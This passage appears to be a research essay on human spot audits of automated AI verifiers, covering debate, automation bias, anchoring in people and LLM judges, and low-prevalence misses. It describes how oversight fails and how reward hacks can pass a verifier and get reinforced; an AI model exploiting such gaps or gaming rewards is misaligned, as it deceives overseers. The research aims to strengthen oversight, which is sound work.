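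A hint does not always narrow a reviewer's attention. *First Come First Served* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which reviewers saw an existing comment about one kind of bug. The comment did not make them overlook other kinds, although the researchers had expected it to. A single comment may leave a reviewer freer to look for other problems than a full review does.

Reading the same critique could also make auditors' judgments more alike. In a small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same model-written critique of a conference paper and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers, who had written their own critiques, had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A trial with one paper and four people is very weak evidence, but if a shared critique does bring ratings closer together, the agreement would look like stronger confirmation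 even though the ratings were less independent.

People also miss many mistakes in a model's assessment. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked a model judge's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings with planted errors. They objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. However, they rarely changed their own ratings afterwards, so failing to object to a mistake doesn't always mean adopting it.

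### Evidence without an argument

The most useful recent experiment distinguishes the evidence a model points to from the argument it makes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, had people check whether sentences written by Gemini were factually accurate. A model verifier had already searched the web, chosen quotations, written out its reasoning and reached a verdict. The study focused on 280 sentences where the verifier was least confident and its verdicts were right only 60.5% of the time.

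Separate groups of people saw different parts of the verifier's work. The group that saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict together was about 85% accurate when the verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for people working alone. When the verdict was wrong, this group did significantly worse than people working alone.

Showing only the search results and quotations avoided this trade-off. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the verifier was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy rose from 61.5% to 64.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The quotations presumably showed people where to look without suggesting a conclusion, so they could help even when the verifier had misinterpreted them.

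The cases where the verifier was wrong include false rejects as well as false accepts, so 64.0% isn't a conditional catch rate. Most spot audits sample outputs that the verifier confidently accepted, where its errors may be harder to see.

In a later round, people from the same pool had become better at the task, and the quotations no longer helped them. The fuller assistance, which included reasoning, a verdict and confidence, now lowered their overall accuracy. Assistance that helps novice auditors may therefore make experienced ones less accurate.

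### Did summaries sway the proof graders?

Dekoninck and colleagues faced this problem while building the Open Proof Corpus. After several hundred proofs, they began giving their graders a summary of possible problems written by OpenAI's o4-mini, which they told not to give a verdict. Graders said the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors.

Dekoninck and colleagues then checked for bias by comparing how often the graders agreed with o4-mini's own verdicts before and after the summaries were introduced. They found no significant difference and concluded that the summaries had not biased the graders. This is some evidence of independence, because graders who had begun to follow the model would have agreed with it more often.

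But the agreement rate doesn't distinguish between two kinds of disagreement that matter differently to an audit. Suppose that before the change, graders and the model disagree on 16 of 100 proofs. In eight, the grader catches an error the model missed, and in the other eight, the grader rightly dismisses the model's objection. With summaries, graders examine the model's objections more closely but look less at what it didn't mention, so they now rightly dismiss 12 objections and catch only four missed errors. Agreement is still 84%, but graders catch half as many of the errors the model missed.

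The proofs also changed over time, because Dekoninck and colleagues added more problems from international competitions when models did very well on the national ones. Harder proofs could have lowered agreement while the summaries raised it. The team was more cautious when o4-mini selected which of several proofs to submit for grading, and omitted the summaries in those cases.

A stronger check would give summaries to randomly chosen graders and count how many known errors they catch, particularly errors the model misses. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides material for such experiments. Its five datasets cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and a group of topics that includes law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Most contain long solutions, some correct and some flawed, with expert notes that locate or describe the errors.

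Researchers can use these notes to test whether a reviewer who rejects a solution has found the actual error. An auditor may reject a wrong output because of an invented criticism. A conditional catch rate would count that as a catch, even though the same auditor might reject a correct output for an equally bad reason.

Bad criticisms are hard to recognise. Recchia and colleagues tested human experts and models separately on arguments that correctly say whether a program works but give the wrong reason. The experts explained what was wrong with the argument in 26% of cases and the best model in 40%, according to another model that compared their explanations with the notes. The experts often disagreed, so some cases may have been ambiguous. On medical questions chosen to be difficult for models, the best model identified the error in 80% of flawed solutions, compared with 34% for a single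 clinician. The effect of giving people the models' critiques remains to be measured.

### What debate adds

When a single model critiques an output, no opponent challenges its claims. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a remedy called debate, in which two equally capable models argue for opposing answers and expose each other's mistakes, and a judge decides who is right. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than defending one. In a spot audit, one model would attack an output that the verifier had accepted and the other would defend it, so the auditor would hear a reply to each false criticism.

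*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on people who weren't experts. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a technology such as nuclear fusion or supersonic aircraft, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. They could not look anything up. In another arrangement, called consultancy, other participants questioned a single model that argued for either the true or the false statement.

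| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right beforehand | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right afterwards | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |

Debate clearly corrected more people than it misled. Consultancy, in which one persuasive adviser argues unopposed, did not clearly do so, yet it raised participants' average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100. It is therefore a poor aid to an auditor.

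Accuracy after the debates was still just a little better than guessing, and because the study had 92 participants, the true figure could be as low as 47%. Participants started below 50% partly because the study balanced people with a true general belief about the topic against people with a false one.

Of the 92 participants, 39 chose the wrong side, and 35 of those had believed the false statement from the start. A wrong side can win when the judge has to choose between two confident accounts of facts they can't verify. In one debate, about American policy in the 1970s, the honest side argued that the United States had held back a real market by banning supersonic flights, and cited Concorde, which began carrying passengers in 1976, as proof that such aircraft worked. The other side argued that nobody can ban an aircraft that doesn't work. That argument was consistent but assumed, falsely,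 that supersonic aircraft didn't work, and a reader who had never heard of Concorde had no way to check it.

An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), also found an advantage for debate: people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately with debate than with consultancy. People reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, while model judges imitating people with various backgrounds reached 78.5%. The gain was largest for people with mainstream views, whereas in Carro and colleagues' study people who began with a false belief seemed to gain more. So it's unclear which auditors would benefit most from debate.

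Consultancy is also a weak baseline for debate, since the adviser argues for a wrong answer half the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports no known published test in which debate or a similar method beat letting people question a frontier model freely. When Jain and colleagues showed people two opposing arguments about a sentence, accuracy hardly changed, whether the verifier's own verdict was right or wrong. People may have ignored the arguments, in which case the arguments left their independence intact but did not help them.

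Debate helped model judges less reliably than it helped people. In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When seven copies of one model discussed a debate, judges in the minority gave up a right answer more often than a wrong one (16.5% compared with 8.6%). The pattern reversed on panels of different models (11.1% compared with 27.8%).

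Small groups that discussed a debate after reading it became more confident but no more accurate. A majority vote of three separate human verdicts, by contrast, was right 62.5% of the time, compared with 43.1% before the debate. An audit that uses debate should probably collect each auditor's verdict before the auditors discuss it.

All these debates started from a prewritten true statement and a prewritten false one, so they tested persuasion rather than finding errors. In an audit, the attacking model must first find the fault. If both debaters share the verifier's blind spot, they will argue about something else, and the earlier calculation applies to the attacker as it does to a critic. Stronger models may make this worse. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best, but all four succeeded less often as the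 overseen system grew stronger.

### Paying a person to find the fault

A person can play the attacker instead, without seeing the model's list. That keeps the search independent, but telling people to find faults doesn't make them good at it. The unaided people in Saunders and colleagues' experiment were told to do this, and they found only 27% of the intended flaws. McAleese and colleagues' contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and took about 50 minutes per example, yet they caught far fewer inserted bugs than the models did. The main reason seems to have been that they made fewer comments, though some also lacked knowledge of the particular libraries.

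The contractors who inserted those bugs could try each one on a model critic, and were asked to use bugs that the critic missed in at least one of three attempts. The resulting bugs were noticeably subtler and harder for the research team to find, as the theory of correlated failure predicts when people and models have trouble with the same things.

An audit could reverse this incentive by paying reviewers only for confirmed faults in outputs the verifier had accepted. Reviewers would then earn nothing for repeating faults the verifier had already caught. They would also be tempted to submit weak objections, so someone else would have to check each one, as a second model does in OSVerify. None of these experiments tried such a bounty. It could uncover errors that a routine audit misses, but it would not give a conditional catch rate, because reviewers would choose the outputs where they expected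 to find faults.

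## Should auditors see the automated verdict first?

An auditor who never reads a critique or a debate may still know whether the verifier accepted the output. Knowing the verdict may lead the auditor to check less carefully, which is called automation bias. An auditor who does check may still settle too close to the first answer they saw, which psychologists call *anchoring*.

Both effects make the conditional catch rate hard to measure. Suppose an auditor who hadn't seen the verdict would catch a share *c* of the verifier's false accepts, but an auditor who has seen it goes along with it on a share *d* of those. The audit then records a catch rate of

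c(1 − d).

A 40% catch rate could come from an auditor who can spot 80% of the errors but defers to the automated verdict half the time, or from one who never defers but can spot only 40%. Their data look the same, even though the first auditor needs a different procedure and the second needs more knowledge.

An audit can handle the verdict in four ways:

| When the auditor sees the verdict | Cost | What the data can measure |
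|---|---|---|
| Before judging | Deference lowers the catch rate by an unknown amount | How often people overrule a verdict they have seen |
| Never | The auditor gets no help from correct verdicts | The conditional catch rate |
| After recording a judgement | An extra step for every output | The conditional catch rate, and how often the verdict changes people's minds |
| Only after disagreeing with it | A second look at each disagreement, but none at shared errors | The conditional catch rate, if the first judgements stay on file |

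These measurements all need ground truth. An estimate of the conditional catch rate, the share of the verifier's missed errors that auditors catch, is free of the verdict's influence only if auditors make their judgements before they know the verdict.

Auditors who know that their sample contains only accepted outputs know every verdict in advance, even if it isn't shown on screen. According to *Confirmation bias*, even guessing what a model would claim may bias evaluators towards that claim before the evaluation begins. To keep verdicts hidden, an audit therefore has to mix in outputs that the verifier rejected.

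### Cancers the computer missed

Medical imaging provides the most direct evidence, because researchers can compare a reading with a known diagnosis. A study led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham comes close to measuring how often people catch a model's misses with and without seeing its verdict. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026), ten readers judged 60 mammograms unaided, and again six weeks later with marks from a commercial AI system. The set included 14 cancers that the AI did not mark. Readers caught a median of 71% of these cancers unaided, but only 39% when they could see the AI's marks.

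By the formula above, it is as if the readers had gone along with the AI on about 45% of the cancers they would otherwise have caught. Eye-tracking showed only slightly fewer and shorter fixations on these images when the readers had the AI's marks, so they may have looked at many of the cancers and judged them differently.

Wrong marks did less harm than missing ones. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, readers cleared 39% with the marks and 21% without them. A reader can examine a wrong mark and dismiss it, but has nothing to examine when a mark is missing. In a spot audit, an output that the verifier accepted is more like a case with a missing mark. The study was a small pilot, and every reader worked unaided first, so other changes between the two sessions may have contributed to the difference.

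Experience helps, but it may not help enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
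|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps are probably larger than they would be in a clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the system was simulated and erred unusually often. As Diagnostic Imaging notes, the study also had no unaided readings, so it can't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misjudged anyway.

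*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* does include that comparison. It used brain scans on which the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable in both conditions. But each group made only 30 readings per condition, and the AI's errors on these scans were all false alarms, which the Nottingham readers handled better than misses.

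### Recording a judgement first

Radiologists can also read an image before they see the AI's result. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared this order with showing the result from the start. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results immediately, while eight recorded provisional diagnoses before seeing the results and could then revise them.

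When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start agreed with it 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who judged first. On findings that experts seldom dispute, radiologists who saw the AI's results from the start were slightly more accurate when the AI was right (96% compared with 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% compared with 66%). With so few participants, the last difference could easily be due to chance.

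Radiologists who saw the results immediately also agreed more with one another (kappa of 0.55 versus 0.49). Showing auditors the same verdict can therefore inflate their agreement, as showing them the same critique might.

The radiologists who judged first rarely changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. The AI matched the majority verdict of earlier expert readers on 94% of findings and the radiologists matched it on 90–91%, so the radiologists would probably have been more accurate if they had revised more often. This reluctance does little harm in a spot audit, because the catch rate is based on the first judgement. It matters more if the revised judgement decides what happens to the output.

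### Judging first without checking first

Recording a judgement before seeing the automated verdict helps only if the auditor has already checked the work. In both experiments in *Confirmation bias*, participants recorded an answer before they saw the model's, but they had little to base it on. Most had no training in the subjects tested, which were contract law, evidence law, medicine or surgery, and grammar or translation in Lojban. Each question had two possible answers.

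In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each and gave a probability for each answer. They then questioned GPT-3.5 as they liked and answered again. They knew the model was usually right but not always, and its answer was right for three of each person's four questions. Half of the participants first read model-written arguments for both answers. Some participants also learned they could earn a bonus if their way of questioning the model helped another AI do better.

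People were right 55% of the time beforehand and 71% afterwards, but the model alone was right 75% of the time. The average probability they gave to the model's answer rose from about 53% to 81%, but it rose less when the model was wrong, often because people had gotten the model to contradict itself. Knowing about the bonus made no clear difference.

Reading both arguments did not clearly improve overall accuracy, which was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them. But people who read them moved less towards the model's answer and were more often right when the model was wrong. This is encouraging for audits, although the second effect comes from an unplanned, exploratory analysis.

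In the second experiment, 106 freelancers had much more opportunity to check GPT-4's answers. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they recorded a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4. GPT-4 was again right on 75% of the questions.

The list didn't help. People with it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without it. Among the 67 people in the first wave, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse. The 39 people in the second wave had clearer instructions and could earn $15 for each correct answer, and the list made no detectable difference for them. The quality of the list may partly explain these results, since experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions would guide a non-expert well.

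After their research, people in both groups were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong and even when they could earn the bonus. The paper suggests that their confidence rose whenever they found support for any of the model's claims, including claims that didn't settle the question. An auditor who sees a wrong verdict first can therefore become more confident in it after twenty minutes of checking.

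Ten other people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers and were right 73% of the time. People with similar accuracy can catch very different shares of GPT-4's errors. Someone who always accepts GPT-4's answer is right 75% of the time but catches none of its errors, while a person who is right 73% of the time, and whose errors are independent of GPT-4's, catches 73% of GPT-4's errors. The ten people's scores ranged from 50% to 90%, so the group is too small to show how independent unaided researchers' errors are of GPT-4's.

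### Does it matter that the verdict comes from an AI?

Government policies often rely on people to overrule mistaken algorithms. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded from earlier research that people can't reliably do what the policies ask. But people may also be slow to overrule a colleague. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tried to isolate the effect of believing that an error came from an AI.

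In one study, 1,339 teachers in Greece reviewed a student's exercise that already had a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were right, so the teachers could work out the fair mark. For some teachers the fair mark was 8, so the suggested mark was too harsh, and for others it was 2, so the suggested mark was too lenient. Half of each group believed that a colleague had given the suggested mark, and half believed that an AI had.

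| Suggested mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the remaining error in the harsh case by 0.30 points, or 22%. In the lenient case, it made no detectable difference. The effect in the harsh case was clear among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, but the evidence that the effect differed between these groups and other teachers is weaker.

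Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026) presents the experiment as a warning about human oversight in general. For a spot audit, though, the lenient case matters more, because a mark that is too high resembles a false accept. In that case, teachers deferred no more to an AI than to a colleague, but they still ended up almost two points from the fair mark, even though they could have calculated it from the list. Because nobody marked the exercise without a suggestion, we can't tell how much of this error came from anchoring and how much from teachers' generosity.

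### When reviewers' corrections become the labels

Developers often judge a verifier against people's verdicts, so if those people are influenced by the verifier's verdict, it can look better than it is. Dietz and colleagues call uncritical approval of a model's labels the *rubber-stamp effect*. They write about relevance judgements, which record whether a document answers a search query.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect on a different labelling task. They had 410 people assign themes to quotations from community discussions, some with labels suggested by a model and some without. People with suggestions felt more confident and often adopted them, which changed the mix of labels. When the researchers used these labels to evaluate the model, its measured performance rose significantly, even though the model hadn't changed. The themes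 were partly a matter of opinion, so adopting a suggestion wasn't always a mistake.

Auditors who label results without seeing the model's verdict can reveal a failure that they might miss if they were correcting the model's labels. Dietz and colleagues used a model judge to reorder the results of search systems, then had the same judge score the new order. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 by the judge's labels, where 1 is a perfect ranking, but only 0.68 to 0.72 by human labels. The gap would probably have been smaller if the human assessors had started from the judge's labels and corrected only what seemed clearly wrong.

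### Looking again only at disagreements

In breast screening, two radiologists typically read each mammogram separately, and the programme arbitrates if they disagree, according to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. An audit can save time in the same way by having a human and a verifier judge each item separately, then reviewing only the items on which they disagree.

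The weakness is that those agreements include the errors both checkers made. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, the verifier passed ten wrong ones. If the auditor catches three, arbitration can confirm them, but the other seven go into the records as correct. The verifier then appears to have made three false accepts instead of ten, and the auditor appears to have caught 100% of them instead of 30%.

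Disagreements are useful for finding errors, but they give a distorted picture of how often people and the verifier agree on ordinary outputs. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of political bias in language models, had two annotators score 50 pairs of responses without seeing the model judges' scores. Half of the pairs were chosen at random and half came from disagreements. On the random half, weighted kappa was 0.69 between Claude, one of the judges, and the annotators, compared with 0.81 between the annotators themselves. On the disagreement half, the annotators' agreement with each other was 0.67, but Claude's agreement with them was only 0.24.

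### Model judges follow earlier verdicts too

Verifiers can lose their independence in the same way. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) added a note to the judge's instructions saying that the text was a revision and giving an earlier low score. The score was a random number. Seven of eight models gave lower scores with the note, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.7 points on a five-point scale.

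The team also tested earlier labels on industry classification data with human verdicts. A wrong earlier label prevented 48% of the corrections the judge would otherwise have made, and changed 10% of its correct verdicts to wrong ones. Neither asking models to reason step by step nor telling them to ignore the note reduced the effect on scores.

Access to evidence didn't prevent the problem either. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested judges that could run code and inspect files. Before judging, each judge read a false statement that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The statement overturned up to 40% of the judges' correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the task. In most of these cases, the two Claude judges investigated and reached the right conclusion, but then gave the verdict attributed to the expert.

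On four of the five sets of tasks, a false claim of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false claim of success. Teachers also deferred more to an AI when it was harsh. These judges may therefore resist a false "accepted" somewhat better than a false "rejected", but not completely.

Earlier verdicts therefore need to be hidden from models as well as from people. If the verifier can read an earlier human verdict, or a second model judge can read the first one's score, their agreement no longer counts as independent confirmation.

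Earlier verdicts can also be useful. When shown the expert's claim, one judge in Brown and colleagues' study corrected 30% of the verdicts that had been wrong. A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews cut the share of correct verdicts overturned from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the share of wrong verdicts corrected from 30% to 12%.

### What hiding the verdict costs

In the Google DeepMind fact-checking experiment, seeing the verifier's reasoning and verdict helped people when the verifier was right and misled them when it was wrong. If the verifier is usually right, hiding its verdict may cause more mistakes overall.

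Suppose that 50 of 1,000 accepted outputs are wrong. Suppose also that seeing the verdict lowers the auditor's false rejection rate on correct outputs by five percentage points and the catch rate on wrong outputs by 32 points, the drop in the Nottingham study. The auditor then wrongly rejects about 48 fewer correct outputs and misses 16 more wrong ones. That makes about 32 fewer mistakes in total, even though the auditor catches far fewer false accepts. In this example, hiding the verdict is better if missing a wrong output is more than about three times as bad as rejecting a correct one.

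People don't always benefit from a correct verdict, though. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they had seen themselves. The study suggests giving each case either to the AI or to a radiologist working alone.

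Hiding the verdict can also slow auditors down, but the evidence is mixed. *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, a guide from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, cites several studies in which radiologists read faster with the computer's marks visible from the start and did only slightly worse. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, however, both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. Schroeder and colleagues' annotators were no faster with suggestions, although an extra question about them may have slowed the work.

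Hiding the verdict also leaves auditors to work without support. University of New Hampshire's *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that grading long answers from scratch is slow and tedious, and that people interpret the criteria differently or change them as they go. It suggests having experts decide what information a good answer must contain, then using a model to find that information in each answer. Auditors can also get help that doesn't reveal the verdict, such as search results or a way to run the code.

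These drawbacks are easiest to justify in a spot audit. If auditors defer to the verdict, the developer will overestimate how reliable the verifier is on the outputs nobody reads. Avoiding that error is worth slowing down a few hundred judgements.

The case for hiding the verdict at first is weaker when a person reviews every output before release and the verifier is usually right. Even then, reviewers can record a judgement before seeing the verdict and revise it afterwards. The final decision benefits from the verdict, and the first judgement still shows what the reviewer would have caught alone.

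## Why do auditors miss failures that are rare?

Even auditors who never see the verifier's verdict will soon notice that most outputs are fine. In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, 10% were wrong, but only 1.1% of the accepted ones were, so someone reading accepted outputs would encounter about one wrong output in every 91.

Psychologists have studied two effects that might explain why people miss rare failures. In the *prevalence effect*, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In the *vigilance decrement*, people get worse at detecting targets the longer they spend on a task. Breaks might reverse the vigilance decrement, but a well-rested auditor who expects almost no failures can still miss one.

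### Rare weapons in luggage

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published the founding experiments on the prevalence effect in 2005. Volunteers looked for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Later studies also found the effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

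How often each particular target appears also matters. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the game's 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted these items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. This is a problem for audits because a verifier may let through many kinds of fault, each much rarer than faults as a whole.

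### Why the threshold rises

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell targets from non-targets from how much evidence they want before they say "target". Suppose each output leaves the auditor with an impression of how suspicious it is. Right outputs score 0 on average, wrong ones score d′, and both vary around their averages in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The auditor rejects anything above a threshold *t*. Then

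catch rate = Φ(d′ − t), and false-alarm rate = Φ(−t),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The distance d′ is the auditor's sensitivity.

Take an auditor with a d′ of 2 who reads 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong.

| | Threshold of 1 | Threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught, of 100 | 84 | 50 |
| Right outputs rejected, of 900 | 143 | 20 |
| Total mistakes | 159 | 70 |

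If half the outputs were wrong, an auditor would make the fewest mistakes with a threshold of 1. When only a tenth are wrong, raising the threshold to 2 cuts total mistakes by more than half, although the auditor then misses half the faults. Auditors who want to be right as often as possible will therefore miss more faults when faults are rare, even though they are no worse at recognising them.

This is roughly what happens in experiments. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds rose by about 1.8 standard deviations on average, while their sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts, which can mean that studies with weak results went unpublished. Professional searchers did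 not differ reliably from novices.

People also stop looking sooner when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes how searchers then look at fewer objects and answer "absent" faster. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* offers another explanation, that people's minds wander more often when there is seldom anything to find.

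Stopping early can be sensible for someone who wants to save time. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, derives how long a person should check a draft if the chance of finding a fault rises with time but with diminishing returns. Let *q* be the share of drafts with a fault and κ the average time it takes to find a fault that is there. The best checking time is

κ ln(q/q†),

where q† is the fault rate below which checking isn't worth the time. A person who follows this rule misses a share q†/q of the faults. In Lijo's example, finding a fault takes five minutes on average and missing one costs ten hours, which puts q† at about 0.85%. If 8.5% of drafts have a fault, the person should check each for about 11.5 minutes and will miss a tenth of the faults. If 1.7% do, the person should check for 3.5 minutes and will miss half.

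The rule is a poor guide for a spot audit, though, because a missed fault also makes the verifier look more reliable than it is. Auditors therefore need to check each output for longer than would be worthwhile if they cared only about that output.

### Does attention fade during a session?

Worries about vigilance go back to the Second World War, when radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes. In laboratory studies, Norman Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They too did worse after half an hour. Such findings led to rules on breaks, including a break every 20 to 30 minutes for airport baggage screeners.

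Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested for the effect in real breast screening in England, where two people read each woman's mammograms, in batches with a median of 35 women. If attention fades during a batch, two readers who use the same order will both be at their worst on the women at the end. In the trial, the second reader went through half of the batches in the opposite order, so that at least one reader would be fresh for each woman.

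The trial covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers at 46 centres, and the change of order made no difference. Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women when they used opposite orders and 0.87% when they used the same order. Individual readers were as likely to detect a cancer in the 40th case as in the first. But the share of women they wanted to recall for more tests fell from 6.4% to 4.6% over those 40 cases.

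Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, used the same data to examine longer sessions. They could also count cancers found within three years of screening, which readers might have missed. As readers worked through up to 200 cases without a 20-minute break, the share of cancers they caught did not fall, but the recall rate fell from 4.66% to 3.24% and the average time per case from 74 seconds to 55.

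The most likely explanation is again a rising threshold. These readers start out recalling women on slight suspicion, so they can ignore their weakest suspicions and miss few additional cancers. In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, while detected cancers fell by 5%. A rising threshold causes more misses when the auditor is already reluctant to object.

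Breast screening is a better guide to auditing than radar monitoring, because a mammogram or a program stays on the screen until the reader has finished, while a radar signal disappears. The reader also chooses when to take a break. In one study of baggage screeners, people who could work for up to an hour and choose their own breaks found as many simulated threats as people limited to 20 minutes, though detection fell over time when bags came quickly. The case for enforcing short audit sessions is therefore weak, at least if auditors control their own pace. But following a long proof may tire people in ways that reading a mammogram for a minute does not.

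### When faults are both rarer and harder

A verifier removes wrong outputs, which makes faults rarer and raises the auditor's threshold. It also lowers d′, because it removes the obvious faults and leaves those that are harder to recognise. The next table continues the example with some subtle faults that have a d′ of only 1.

| Catch rate | Obvious faults | Subtle faults |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for common faults | 84% | 50% |
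| Threshold for rare faults | 50% | 16% |

Either change alone lowers the catch rate from 84% to 50%, and both together lower it to 16%. Reward hacks are likely to be in the bottom right-hand cell, because the verifier passes them and, early in training, a new kind of hack may appear in very few outputs. If the model then learns to produce the hack often, auditors will notice it more easily, but by then the reward will already have reinforced it.

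The table also suggests that many experiments overstate what auditors would catch in practice. When Zhu and colleagues tested students on mathematics answers, half of the answers were wrong. People who expect that many faults will object more readily than auditors who see one in 91. To estimate the conditional catch rate for a real audit, an experiment should show people faults about as often as the audit would, or at least measure how the rate changes with the frequency of faults.

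### Why a majority can do worse than one person

Having several people read each output and going with the majority can cause more rare failures to be missed. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students classified pictures of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, and majority votes among seven students missed even more.

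To see why, let *p* be the probability that one person catches a fault, and suppose that three people judge it independently. The majority is right if all three catch it or exactly two do:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

Subtracting *p* gives the gain over a single person, which simplifies to

p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

A majority vote is right more often than one person if *p*, the chance that each person is right, is more than one half, and less often if *p* is below one half. With the students' average of 48.9%, a majority of three would be right 48.4% of the time. The loss is larger if each person catches 40% of faults, since a majority of three then catches 35% and a majority of seven catches 29%.

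The students got no feedback during the main task, but the researchers had told them how many cells would be cancerous. They therefore all had the same reason to say "healthy", and adding voters does not remove a shared bias. Auditors who know that the verifier is 99% accurate likewise all have a reason to assume it is right.

Auditors could instead recheck an item whenever any one of them objects. If three auditors each miss 51.1% of faults independently, all three will miss the same fault only 13% of the time. Their errors are usually correlated, so the real figure would be higher, and the rule would also flag every false alarm that any of them raises. A similar rule worked for AICET's model judges.

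### Balanced feedback and recalibration

Epping and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias in a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. Two of the team work for Centaur Labs, the company behind the platform. The 290 participants again classified blood cells. Two-thirds of the images counted as unlabelled work, and 20% of those showed cancerous cells. The other third were test images, on which participants got immediate feedback.

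The experiment set the share of cancerous cells in the test images at either 20%, as in the real work, or 50%. It also had participants either answer yes or no, or give the probability that a cell was cancerous.

When 20% of the cells in the feedback were cancerous, people missed roughly 35–40% of the cancerous cells in the real work and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the healthy ones. Balanced feedback reduced the misses but increased the false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer. The balanced feedback changed people's thresholds for flagging a cell, even though the real work was the same.

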